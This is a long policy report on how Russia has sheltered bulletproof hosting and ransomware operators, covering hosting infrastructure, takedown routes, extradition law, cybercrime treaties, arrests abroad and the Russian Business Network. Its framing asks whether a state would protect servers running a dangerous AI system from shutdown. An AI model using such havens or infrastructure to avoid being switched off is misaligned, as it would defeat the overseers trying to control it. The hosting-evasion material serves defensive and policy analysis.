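# Russia's sheltering of criminal hosting and ransomware, and what it implies for servers running a dangerous AI system

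## How bulletproof hosting works and why the country matters

Bulletproof hosting providers rent out servers and internet addresses and promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. For about two decades, much of this business has operated from Russia, alongside gangs that break into foreign companies and hold their data to ransom. Russia does not extradite its citizens and has seldom prosecuted those who harm only foreigners.

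If a dangerous AI system were running on servers in a country that refused to help shut it down, would that country protect the servers or switch them off for reasons of its own? Russia's treatment of cybercrime is probably the closest precedent, since foreign governments have asked it many times to act against people and machines on its soil that were doing damage elsewhere. A country whose authorities do not act in such cases, whether from choice, corruption or incapacity, is a haven. How much a haven can shelter depends on how the hosting business works, because much of that business usually lies outside the haven's borders.

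### What a bulletproof host consists of

An ordinary hosting company rents out internet-connected computers in a data centre, either whole or as virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. A bulletproof host sells the same service to criminals. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, lists what these customers run: phishing pages, download servers for malware, sites where extortionists publish stolen files and bargain with victims, and command servers, which send instructions to infected computers. A large set of infected computers that someone controls together without their owners' knowledge is called a botnet. One host can serve hundreds of criminals at once, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025).

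Early bulletproof hosts typically used physical servers in countries with weak computer-crime laws. Criminals now mostly rent disposable virtual servers, as Intel 471 describes. The host often leases the capacity for these servers from a legitimate company, sometimes through one or two resellers, instead of owning the hardware. That company may not know who the final customer is.

The machines need internet addresses, which come in blocks. Each block in use belongs to an autonomous system, a network or group of networks run by one operator and identified by a number. The autonomous system announces to other networks how to reach the block. A host that wants to manage its own addresses gets an autonomous system number from an internet registry. It also needs at least one upstream carrier, a larger network that connects it to the rest of the internet. If every carrier drops the host, its machines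 keep running, but nobody outside can reach them.

Each lease, address block and carrier contract has to be in somebody's name, so bulletproof hosts use shell companies. A host can register one wherever the formalities are light and replace it once the company's reputation is ruined. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from six countries, therefore advises carriers to vet new customers. It recommends, for instance, confirming bank details with a one-cent payment and making the customer send the carrier a code, because some hosts use e-mail accounts that can receive messages but not send them.

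When defenders block an address, the host moves the customer to another. It can also move whole blocks of addresses to a new autonomous system number, and filters that relied on the old number then stop working. CISA notes that a new number takes two to five business days to obtain. A faster method, fast flux, continually changes the address behind a domain name. According to GovTech Review's *ACSC issues alert about 'fast flux' threat* (2025), the host cycles through infected computers and address records to stay ahead of defenders and police. Blocking an entire autonomous system is a crude response, because hosts spread their machines across several systems and make up only a small part of each.

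The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls the word "bulletproof" pure marketing, and that seems technically right, since the equipment is as easy to disrupt as anyone else's. Customers pay for an operator who will not cooperate and who will try to restore the service after a disruption.

### Machines in one country, operators in another

A host run from Russia may keep many of its machines abroad. Some evidence of how widely criminal hosting spreads comes from Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure*. In late 2025 analysts at the security company noticed that the attackers in several ransomware incidents had used Windows machines with the same two computer names. The names turned out to come from ready-made templates in a legitimate program, VMmanager, with which hosting companies create virtual machines. Every copy of a template carries the same name. (The analysts checked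 this by renting a server from one such host, and it arrived with one of the two names.)

They then searched the internet for machines with template names. On 19 December 2025, nearly 27,000 machines had one of the four most common names. Russia was the leading location for two of the names, Germany for another and the Netherlands for the fourth. Stark Industries Solutions, a host that the European Union sanctioned in May 2025 for enabling Russian state-sponsored hackers, was the leading provider for both the most common name in Russia and the most common name in Germany. Criminals had used machines with these names in attacks with LockBit, Conti and Qilin, three well-known kinds of ransomware.

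This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the software is popular, many of the machines must be in legitimate use, and Sophos inferred their locations from internet addresses. Still, it fits a market in which a buyer can get much the same server in Moscow or Frankfurt. A buyer might choose Frankfurt because a server on a legitimate Western network blends in with those around it.

"A Russian host" can mean a host whose owner lives in Russia, whose company is registered there or whose machines are in Russian data centres, and the three can be in different countries. An operator in St Petersburg with servers in Amsterdam may be safe from arrest, but the Dutch police can seize his servers. Criminals understand the difference. *The Kremlin is providing a safe harbor for ransomware* (Bajak, 2021), an Associated Press report, describes a quarrel on a Russian-language forum after an American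 and European police operation caught the gang of a ransomware seller known as Bugatti. Other members blamed him for sloppiness and for recruiting foreigners. One long-standing member, who wrote that "Mother Russia will help," was angriest that Bugatti had let Western authorities seize servers he could have kept in Russia.

### What each part of a ransomware business needs from a server

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files, usually after copying them, so that the attacker can demand payment. Its developers mostly rent it to affiliates, who break into victims' networks and share the ransom with the developers. *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, puts the usual split at 80 percent for the affiliate and 20 percent for the developers. Other specialists sell access to networks they have broken into,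 rent out servers or launder the proceeds.

The groups involved in ransomware have different needs. Developers want a few servers that last, because the site with the stolen files and the negotiation portal have to stay up while victims decide whether to pay. An affiliate needs a command server and somewhere to put the stolen data, perhaps only for one attack, and can then discard the machine. Sellers of access have to advertise on criminal forums, so they need someone to keep those forums online. Launderers care more about finding exchanges that will take their cryptocurrency than about hosting. A single host serves several of these groups at once, and payments sometimes reveal its customers. For example, TRM Labs traced payments from addresses linked to the Sinobi ransomware group to a bulletproof host called Bearhost.

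The trades have also become more geographically separate. TRM Labs finds that the core administrators are still concentrated in Russia and other places where Western police cannot make arrests, while affiliates turn up in countries that do cooperate, including one in Ghana. A Russian refusal to act therefore protects the administrators much better than the affiliates, who carry out most of the break-ins.

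### The route of a takedown request

A takedown is the removal, seizure or disconnection of servers or domain names. Suppose technicians at an Ohio hospital find that an intruder has copied patient files to an unfamiliar server. They look up the server's IP address in a public registry, which lists the hosting company that holds it and an email address for complaints, and they write to the company.

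A legitimate host would normally investigate the complaint and cut the customer off. A bulletproof host may simply not answer. CISA describes others that reply from temporary e-mail accounts or demand burdensome documentation before they will consider a request. In the meantime, the host can warn the customer and give him a new IP address. But if the machine belongs to a legitimate company further up the chain of leases, the hospital can write to that company, which may shut the machine down.

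The upstream carrier can stop carrying the host's traffic without a court order if its contract allows this. Carriers hesitate, partly because innocent customers may share the same network. CISA and its partners suggest that carriers agree on a fixed blocking period, such as 90 days, and repeat it until the abusive customers have gone. A host that loses one carrier will look for another, and a carrier in Russia has little reason to turn it away over attacks on American hospitals.

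The domain registrar, which sold the server's readable name, can suspend that name, and the server's location hardly matters. An American company runs the central register of .com names, so an American court can take one away even if the server is in Siberia. But the server keeps running, and malware that contains its numeric address or a list of spare names will still find it. Many ransomware gangs also put their leak sites on Tor, an anonymity network whose addresses do not come from registrars.

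Somebody has to enter the building to get the disks or the operator. American agents have no powers to do that abroad, so they turn to the local police. They can ask informally, and a willing force may open its own case. For searches, seizures and evidence that will stand up in court, they generally need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for one state to request these from another. A prosecutor drafts the request and the justice ministry sends it to its counterpart in the other country. Officials there check it against their own law and the relevant treaty, then pass it to local investigators, and the results come back by the same path. This can take many months even between friendly governments. The request also has to describe the suspect and the evidence, which is risky if the officials who receive it are on good terms with him.

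If the host's state does nothing, the request goes no further. Treaties on legal assistance commonly let a state refuse a request that it believes threatens its security or other essential interests. The state can also ignore the request, since no outside court can make it search a building.

Foreign investigators can still pursue targets beyond the border, including carriers, registrars, leased machines in other countries, and suspects on holiday abroad. They can also break into the criminals' systems. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said it had taken control of LockBit's services, according to CoinDesk's *Russian-Speaking Groups Responsible for Majority of Crypto Ransomware Attacks in 2023* (2024). A state's inaction protects the people and hardware on its territory, but it cannot by itself keep them connected to anyone else.

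### The rule that spares victims at home

Russian criminals are safe from their own police only if they spare Russian targets. Karen Kazaryan, who ran an industry-backed internet research institute in Moscow, told Bajak, "Just don't ever work against your country and businesses in this country." He added that stealing from Americans was fine. Nobody has produced a written version of this rule, but some software is built to follow it. Many ransomware programs check the computer's language or keyboard settings before encrypting anything, and quit if they find Russian or, in many cases, another language of the former Soviet Union. Silicon UK's *Three quarters Of Ransomware Payments Go To Russian Hackers* describes such code covering Russia and the rest of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of post-Soviet countries.

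The route a complaint takes suggests why criminals would avoid Russian victims. A victim in Ohio has to reach the Russian police through two governments, while a victim in Omsk can walk into the police station. A gang that leaves Russians alone avoids local complaints to the one authority that could easily arrest it. Sparing neighbouring countries also avoids trouble with governments that Moscow may want to oblige.

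How far the state's role goes beyond indifference is disputed. In April 2021 the US Treasury said that Russian intelligence had cultivated and co-opted criminal hackers and given them a safe harbour; the Russian embassy declined to discuss the alleged ties when Bajak asked. Obeying the rule does not guarantee safety either. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that studies the Russian underground, describes the haven as conditional and selective, with protection that follows the state's interests. Intel 471 found that by April 2026 a Moscow court had placed the operator of Media Land under house arrest. Five months earlier, the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* had described Media Land as a critical enabler of crime worldwide.

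### How much ransomware money goes to groups linked to Russia

The best recent estimate, from TRM Labs' *New TRM Report Reveals Russian-speaking Groups Dominate Ransomware*, is that Russian-speaking groups received at least 69 percent of all ransomware proceeds in 2023, more than $500 million. Chainalysis, another tracing company, put their share at 74 percent in 2021, or over $400 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

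Both companies identify which cryptocurrency addresses belong to which ransomware group and add up what those addresses received. TRM Labs' *Comrades in Crime* then classifies the groups by whether they use Russian. According to Computing's *Three-quarters of ransomware payments flowing to Russia*, Chainalysis counted a ransomware strain as Russian if it had links to Evil Corp, a gang based in Russia, if it avoided victims in post-Soviet countries, or if other signs such as language and location pointed to Russia.

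The weak part is sorting groups by whether they are in Russia. Russian is a first language for millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, so a Russian-speaking group may not be in Russia. Avoiding post-Soviet victims is not a reliable sign either. Akira, the top earner of 2025 with about $150 million, does not check for a Russian keyboard to spare such victims, but TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) cites other evidence that Akira's developers come from Russia or the region around it.

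A group's leaders also don't keep all of its income. If affiliates keep four fifths of each ransom and some of them live in Ghana or Iran, much of the money that the estimates assign to a Russian-speaking group never reaches Russia. Chainalysis estimated that only 13 percent of the funds sent from ransomware addresses to exchanges and other services reached users it believed to be living in Russia, according to East-West Digital News. That estimate is uncertain, since launderers work hard to hide where they live.

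The totals are also uncertain because tracing misses addresses, sometimes most of them. Thomson Reuters reported that, in a check against three criminal services whose addresses were already known, Chainalysis had identified 25, 79 and 95 percent of the sample. None of the three was a ransomware group, so we can infer little from the test about the size of the error here. But if tracing misses more addresses for some groups than for others, the estimated Russian share could be too high or too low. Totals also grow as investigators find more addresses. Chainalysis raised its estimate of 2024 ransom payments from $813 million to $892 million a year later, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

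Finally, the market behind the 69 percent figure has since broken up. According to TRM Labs' *Comrades in Crime* (2024), two groups, LockBit and ALPHV, took at least $320 million of the 2023 proceeds, and police have disrupted both. In 2025 TRM Labs counted 161 active kinds of ransomware, 93 of them new. Russian speakers may well still take most of the money, given where the administrators are, but the 69 percent figure depended so heavily on two groups that we cannot simply apply it to their successors.

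## Extradition: what Russian law forbids and how suspects were caught abroad

Under Article 61 of the *Constitution of the Russian Federation*, as published by the country's Supreme Court, a citizen "may not be deported out of the Russian Federation or extradited to another state." Parliament cannot lift this ban on its own, because it is in the chapter on rights, and amending that chapter would require a specially convened constitutional assembly. The Russian government therefore cannot lawfully extradite a Russian ransomware developer to the United States, even if American prosecutors know his name and address and the Kremlin wants to trade him for a concession.

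Ordinary statutes repeat the rule. CJAD's *Extradition*, a compilation of national laws from the University of Nottingham, includes Article 13 of the Russian criminal code, which forbids extraditing citizens who commit crimes in foreign states. The code of criminal procedure lists Russian citizenship first among the grounds that make extradition inadmissible.

Foreigners in Russia have less protection. Russia may extradite them under a treaty, or without one if the other state would do the same in return. The act must be a crime in both countries, and the Prosecutor General decides. But he may refuse if the act took place on Russian territory, or if Russian investigators have their own case over it. The first exception arguably covers a Moldovan who attacks an Ohio hospital from a flat in Moscow.

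The constitutional ban on extradition covers people and does not protect servers. The criminal procedure code even provides for handing over the instruments of a crime when the extradition itself does not go ahead. The ban therefore does not explain why Russian police would leave a criminal's machines running.

The United States and Russia have no extradition treaty. They do have a treaty on mutual legal assistance, in force since 2002.

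### Prosecuting at home instead

Many other states also refuse to extradite their citizens. When asked about Article 61 in the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Chalker replied that the position was not unusual and that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions (Hansard, 1995). France and Germany, for example, do not extradite their citizens to the United States. But French prosecutors can still charge a Frenchman who extorts American hospitals from Lyon, whereas a haven would neither extradite nor prosecute him.

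The European Convention on Extradition of 1957, which Russia ratified in 1999, requires a state that refuses to extradite its own citizen to pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. The UN convention against organised crime of 2000, to which Russia and the United States are both parties, has a similar rule. The UN convention covers serious cross-border crime by organised groups, and most ransomware gangs fit that description fairly well. Russian prosecutors could bring charges under domestic law, which makes it a crime to break into computers or write malware.

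The duty is limited. Under the organised crime convention, it applies only when nationality is the sole reason for refusing extradition, and Moscow could tell the United States that it is also refusing because the two countries have no extradition treaty. The duty also requires only that Russia submit the case to its prosecutors, so Russia has arguably complied even if they decide the evidence is too weak. Most of that evidence has to come from foreign investigators, because the victims, and often the stolen data, are abroad.

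### Why Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention

The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Its parties agree to outlaw the same basic offences and to preserve and share electronic evidence. They must also extradite suspects or, if they refuse because of the suspect's nationality, put the case to their own prosecutors on request and report the outcome. *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (Cybercrime Convention Committee, 2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026. Kazakhstan, a close ally of Russia, handed over its ratification documents in October, according to *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (lifenews.kz, 2026).

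Russia belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 to 2022 but never joined the convention. Vladimir Putin authorised its signature in 2005, then withdrew the authorisation in 2008. Коммерсантъ's *Володин рассказал о принятии закона для борьбы с киберугрозами* gives Russia's standing objection, that the convention allows cross-border operations without the national police's agreement.

The objection is to Article 32, which lets investigators in one country open data stored in another if they have the consent of someone with lawful authority to disclose it. If a Russian businessman visiting Berlin agreed to log in to his Moscow server for the German police, they could copy his files without asking the Russian government. The convention allows no reservation to this article, so Russia had to accept it or stay out.

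Article 32 involves a real but narrow loss of control, and a government that cares a great deal about sovereignty might refuse it in good faith. But that objection explains little about ransomware, because Article 32 doesn't stop Russian police from arresting a Russian on Russian charges.

### The UN convention that Russia promoted

Russia campaigned through the United Nations for a different treaty. The General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 2019, and states negotiated from 2022 to 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

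Russia wanted the UN convention against cybercrime to also cover "extremism," "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities," but the final treaty covers hacking and fraud, as Meduza explains in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. РИА Новости's *Россия начала процедуру ратификации конвенции ООН против киберпреступности* (2026) therefore overstates Russia's role when it credits the drafting to the country's Prosecutor General's Office. Russia did get its way on sovereignty. The convention has no counterpart to Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, and one of its opening articles denies parties any right to exercise police powers on another party's territory.

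Its extradition rules, in Article 37, would change little for Russia. The offence must be a crime in both countries, and the state that receives the request can still apply its own law, including a ban like Russia's. If it refuses only because the suspect is its citizen, it must submit the case to its prosecutors when asked. Russia already has this duty under the organised crime convention.

The rules on evidence are more useful. Parties can ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Because data can be deleted quickly, a party can also ask for it to be preserved while ministries process the formal request, and each party must keep a contact point available at all hours, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). If a Brazilian bank traced stolen records to a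 host in Novosibirsk, Brazilian police could ask their Russian contact the same night to have the host keep its logs. This would preserve the evidence but leave the server running. Brazil would still need mutual legal assistance to have the server seized, and Russia could refuse.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and in November 2026 Diario Libre counted three, along with 95 signatures. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The United States is not among the signatories on that page, or among the September signatories on the page in the register's English version, Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. As things stand, Russian ratification would create no duty towards the United States.

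Russia signed the UN cybercrime convention on the day it opened for signature, 25 October 2025, but has not ratified it. In April 2026 Konstantin Kosachev, a deputy speaker of the upper house, expected ratification by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Russia may ratify UN cybercrime convention in 2026*. But Вести.ru's *Россия намерена ратифицировать Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности к 2027 г* reports that Artur Lyukmanov of the foreign ministry said the government had set the task for 2027. Meduza reports that Russia, which initiated the treaty, will attach reservations to it. How significant they will be is unknown.

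The first three parties' declarations are discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce the convention. All three have opted out of the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that also use it as one.

Russia already wants to add a supplementary protocol to the UN cybercrime convention. A UN meeting in January 2027 is due to consider whether to negotiate one, and the lawyer Kenneth Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees it as an opening for Russia's agenda of controlling information. States have not yet settled how the convention's own conference will work. Talks in January 2026 failed to reach consensus on the role of outside organisations, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*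 (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

### The norm on the use of territory

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour online, which the UN General Assembly endorsed by consensus. One norm says that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. A later group of experts explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but need not monitor every network in the country.

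On a natural reading, this describes a bulletproof host in St Petersburg quite well. But the norm is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no treaty. The word "knowingly" also lets a government deny responsibility by saying the victim's evidence is unconvincing, and investigators often keep their best evidence secret.

The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" is a more technical obstacle. Under international law, only a state or an international organisation can commit such an act, by breaching one of its international obligations. A gang that extorts money for itself is neither, so Moscow can argue that ordinary ransomware falls outside the norm unless someone proves that the gang acted for a government.

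Lawyers who reject this reading cite an older duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. France and the Netherlands regard that duty as binding online, but Britain and the United States have not accepted this. Even if the duty is binding online, the court can hear a case only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction, and Russia has given no general consent.

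### Arrests on holiday and in transit

American investigators can't get a suspect out of Russia through treaties or norms, so they wait for him to leave. They obtain an indictment, often under seal so that he doesn't know about it, and ask a country he visits to arrest him.

Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, stole card numbers from the payment systems of American restaurants. In July 2014 he took a holiday in the Maldives, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Maldivian police stopped him at the airport and handed him to American agents, who flew him to Guam. Because there was no extradition hearing, Russia had no opportunity to make a rival claim. Its foreign ministry called the arrest a kidnapping. Seleznev's laptop held about 1.7 million stolen card numbers. In 2017 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 27 years.

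More often there is a hearing, and Russia can file its own extradition request. The country holding the suspect then has to choose between the two requests. Under Russia's procedure code the Prosecutor General makes such a choice, and in other countries a minister commonly makes it after the courts have approved one or more of the requests.

Israel faced this choice over Aleksei Burkov, who ran a website selling stolen card numbers. Israeli police arrested him at Ben Gurion airport in December 2015 at American request, and Russia then asked for him too. While the case was pending, Russian police found 9.5 grams of cannabis in the luggage of Naama Issachar, an Israeli-American changing planes in Moscow, and a court sentenced her to seven and a half years in prison. Israeli officials said that Russia had proposed swapping her for Burkov. Israel extradited him to the United States anyway, in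 November 2019, and Putin pardoned Issachar two months later. Burkov was sentenced to nine years in prison. The United States deported him early, in 2021, without announcing any exchange, and Russian police detained him when he landed.

Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik in July 2017 while he was on a beach holiday. American prosecutors accused him of running BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange popular with ransomware gangs. The United States, France and Russia all requested his extradition, and the Greek justice minister ruled that he should go to France first, then to the United States and last to Russia. A French court sentenced him to five years in prison for money laundering. He reached California in August 2022 and pleaded guilty in 2024.

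Vladislav Klyushin owned a Moscow technology company that worked for the Russian government. He and his partners made about $93 million by trading shares using company results they had stolen before publication. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021 when he flew in for a ski trip. Switzerland rejected a Russian request for his extradition and sent him to the United States, where a Boston court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Ivan Ermakov, his co-defendant and a former military intelligence officer, stayed in Russia.

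The most recent contest was over Denis Obrezko, whom Thai police arrested on the island of Phuket on 6 November 2025 at American request. According to iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*, the FBI links him to cryptocurrency payments for a virtual server and a domain name used by Void Blizzard, a Russia-aligned espionage group that broke into at least 11 American companies. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* reports that he once worked for the FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency.

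Russia put him on an international wanted list on 7 January, two months after the arrest, and sought his extradition for organising a criminal group and for theft, according to Gazeta.ru's *Россия добивается выдачи «хакера мирового уровня» из Таиланда* (2026). NewsInfo.Ru's *Мировой хакер арестован на Пхукете* adds that a Russian court ordered his arrest in absentia. Thailand extradited him to the United States instead. He appeared in a Boston court on 9 June 2026 and has pleaded not guilty. *Россиянина экстрадировали из Таиланда в США по делу о хакерских атаках* (2026) reports that Russia's consul general in New York called the affair the seizure of a Russian citizen abroad.

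The timing suggests that Russia charged Obrezko mainly to get him home, though Russian investigators may have learned of real offences only after the Americans pointed him out. Russia lost all four of these contests, but Burkov, Vinnik and Klyushin have since gone home.

### Prisoner exchanges

Klyushin and Seleznev both returned to Russia in the prisoner exchange of 1 August 2024, the largest between Russia and the West since the Cold War. Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, including the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and the former marine Paul Whelan. In return Russia got eight people, most famously Vadim Krasikov, who had murdered a Chechen exile in Berlin. Putin met their plane in Moscow. Klyushin had spent about three years and four months in custody on a nine-year sentence, and Seleznev had been in custody for ten years.

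In February 2025 the United States released Vinnik around the time that Russia freed Marc Fogel, an American teacher serving 14 years for bringing medical marijuana into the country. Vinnik had spent seven and a half years in custody in three countries and had not yet been sentenced on the American charges.

French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a professional basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025 at American request. American prosecutors accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that had attacked about 900 organisations. He denied this. He never reached an American court, because in January 2026 France let him go to Russia in return for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher in a Russian prison. A country that arrests a suspect at American request can therefore trade him to Russia if Russia is holding one of its citizens.

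A Russian hacker given a long American sentence may serve much less of it if Moscow wants him back and has somebody to offer in return, but he can't count on this. Seleznev waited a decade despite his father's position, and he was a small part of the 2024 deal, which was made mainly to exchange a killer for a group of journalists and dissidents.

### The extraditions of 2026

Obrezko was one of three Russians extradited to the United States between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Cyprus sent Searzhudin Aktulayev on 28 August. Prosecutors say he and others used about 255 fake accounts on a freelancers' website to send malicious files to about 80,000 people. Georgia sent Sergei Filimonov, a web developer, who pleaded not guilty in Atlanta on 4 September to helping empty bank accounts through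 fake login pages (Warminsky, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*, 2026).

Citizens of neighbouring countries are caught the same way. In November Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh accused of stealing data from American hospitals and schools with a crew affiliated to the INC and Lynx ransomware groups, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* (2026). None of these four men had reportedly been sentenced when he was extradited, and none has yet been part of a prisoner exchange.

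Maksim Silnikov, a Belarusian who created the Ransom Cartel ransomware, nearly escaped. Spanish police arrested him in July 2023, he fled before they could extradite him, and border guards caught him trying to cross from Poland into Belarus, as Antipov (2026) recounts in *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома*. An American court gave him 16 years. (Poland had earlier caught Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate of the REvil ransomware group, who got 13 years and seven months.)

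It is unclear whether such arrests are becoming more common. Eckel described them in July 2026 as relatively rare these days. Help Net Security cites an FBI count of 157 extraditions in 21 months, up 121 percent, but the count seems to include suspects of every kind. A burst of extraditions can also reflect old arrests, as with Aktulayev, who had been in Cyprus for 15 months.

### What arrests abroad leave running

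Arresting suspects abroad is slow because it depends on when and where they travel. Aktulayev's alleged crimes date from 2016 and 2017, roughly nine years before he appeared before an American judge. The method probably also works best against careless suspects. In 2013 the Russian foreign ministry was already advising citizens who feared American charges to avoid countries that might extradite them. A developer who stays in Russia, or travels only to countries that refuse American extradition requests, can't be caught this way.

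An arrest abroad can still do serious damage to a gang, because suspects bring their devices with them. Thai police seized laptops, phones and digital wallets from the man they arrested in Phuket. The threat of arrest is also a burden on suspects who would like to spend their money in Italy or the Maldives.

The best recent example is the arrest of Vladimir K., a Russian developer for the Qilin ransomware group, which had collected more than $140 million in four years. After Qilin attacked a logistics company in North Rhine-Westphalia in September 2024, German police secretly got into the group's network and his computer and learned that he was planning a trip to Japan, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group*. Japanese police arrested him on holiday in Osaka in May 2026, and Japan extradited him to Germany in October, although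 the two countries have no extradition treaty. The German authorities have identified three other leading members of Qilin and believe that all three are in Russia.

An arrest also does not directly shut down a server. If a gang rents a machine in Moscow, the host will keep running it as long as somebody pays, and colleagues who have the passwords can pay. Filimonov's case shows that arresting a suspect and seizing infrastructure are separate tasks. American authorities seized the domain that held the stolen bank logins in December 2025, about nine months before Georgia handed him over. They could not have seized a server in a Russian data centre, whether or not he was in custody in Atlanta.

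## The Russian Business Network and McColo: hosts cut off by their carriers, 2006 to 2010

The carriers that connect a Russian host to other countries are often foreign companies, which can disconnect it whether or not the Russian government agrees. Between 2007 and 2010, carriers disconnected three networks that criminals depended on: the Russian Business Network in St Petersburg, McColo in California and Troyak, apparently in Kazakhstan.

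### What the Russian Business Network sold

The Russian Business Network (RBN) began in 2006. According to Warren's *Hunt for Russian cybercriminals* (2007), young computer science graduates started it and did some legitimate business before they found that criminals paid better. By 2007 VeriSign, an American internet security company, called the RBN "entirely illegal."

RBN had no website, so buyers had to find it through an instant-messaging account or an obscure forum. They then had to prove they were not police, usually by showing that they were already stealing people's financial data. After that they could rent a dedicated site for about $600 a month, roughly ten times the ordinary price, according to the Washington Post investigation *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* (Krebs, 2007).

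For this price, customers got a server they did not have to keep moving. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that tracks malware, ran samples on isolated computers and recorded which addresses they contacted. Its report *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* (2019), first released in January 2008, counts 2,859 samples that connected to RBN's autonomous system. One strain of Gozi, a program that steals passwords, ran from a single RBN server for about nine months, while other gangs' servers regularly moved from host to host. RBN acted on none of the takedown notices Shadowserver sent it.

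RBN's legal status is unclear. The Economist's *A walk on the dark side in St Petersburg* (2007) reports that it was not registered as a company and that its senior figures used only nicknames. But RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, had accepted RBN as a member, and the registry's spokesman said applicants must supply documents proving a genuine business. RBN must therefore have given the registry papers for some company, real or not.

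RBN's best-known customers were the Rock Group, phishers who stole about $150 million from bank accounts in 2006 by VeriSign's estimate. RBN also hosted child abuse sites. Team Cymru, a research group, linked it to about 60 percent of all cybercrime. In Shadowserver's measurements, however, it ranked tenth among 1,447 networks by the number of distinct malware samples that contacted it over ordinary web connections. The two figures measure different things, and one busy server can do more harm than many idle ones, but RBN was probably one of several large criminal hosts.

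RBN denied the accusations. A spokesman who called himself Jaret told Wired that they were guesswork. Singel (2007), in *Controversial Russian Web Hoster Says Critics Are Rogue, Greedy Xenophobe*, reports that the company also accused VeriSign of spreading misinformation to justify its security contracts.

### How good is the evidence of political protection?

VeriSign's investigators believed that RBN had high-level political backing, according to The Economist. Symantec, another security company, wrote of alleged links to the government, "probably accomplished by bribing officials." Warren writes that RBN's leader, a 24-year-old known as Flyman, was thought to be the nephew of a powerful politician, but does not name the politician or cite a source.

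The most credible accusation came from Andy Auld, who headed e-crime intelligence at Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), the forerunner of the National Crime Agency. Auld, whose agency had investigated RBN, said in 2009 that the network had the police, judiciary and local government of St Petersburg "firmly in its pocket," according to Silicon UK's *Russian Police And Internet Registry Accused Of Aiding Cybercrime*. But the evidence he gave in public was that his officers had met obvious obstacles when they dealt with the Russian police, which indifference could explain as well as corruption.

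Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had a more mundane explanation. He told Krebs that RBN only sold hosting and its customers committed the crimes, so on paper it was "clean." The Russian police also needed a victim's complaint before they could investigate, and since most victims were foreign, nobody had filed one.

Russian police did sometimes act for foreigners in those years. *Hacking Russia* (Menn, 2010) describes a British detective's pursuit of a gang that attacked websites for money. In 2006 a Russian court sentenced three members to eight years each. The detective then went after three men suspected of hiring the gang, but local police said they had too little evidence. The police may have been protecting people higher up, or the evidence may have been weaker against men who had only paid for the attacks. RBN probably paid off officials in St Petersburg,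 but there is very little evidence for the claim that it had a patron in national politics.

### The disappearance of November 2007

Some American internet providers had started blocking RBN's addresses by the time Krebs's article appeared on 13 October 2007. An administrator at one provider said this had greatly reduced spam and infections among its customers. Danny McPherson of Arbor Networks, which sold security services to large providers, warned that blocking a bad network usually just moves it.

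RBN's own carriers then cut it off. Much of its traffic went through the London data centre of Tiscali, an Italian-owned provider. Don Jackson, a researcher at the security company SecureWorks, said that Tiscali cut the connection at SOCA's prompting, according to ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008). VeriSign's Matt Richard said in SC Magazine's *Is this the end of the Russian Business Network?* that a second British carrier, Connections 4 London, followed in early November, leaving RBN with no route to the rest of the internet. Neither carrier confirmed this. Tiscali said it was checking whether a subsidiary had dealt with RBN, and a salesman at Connections 4 London had not heard of it.

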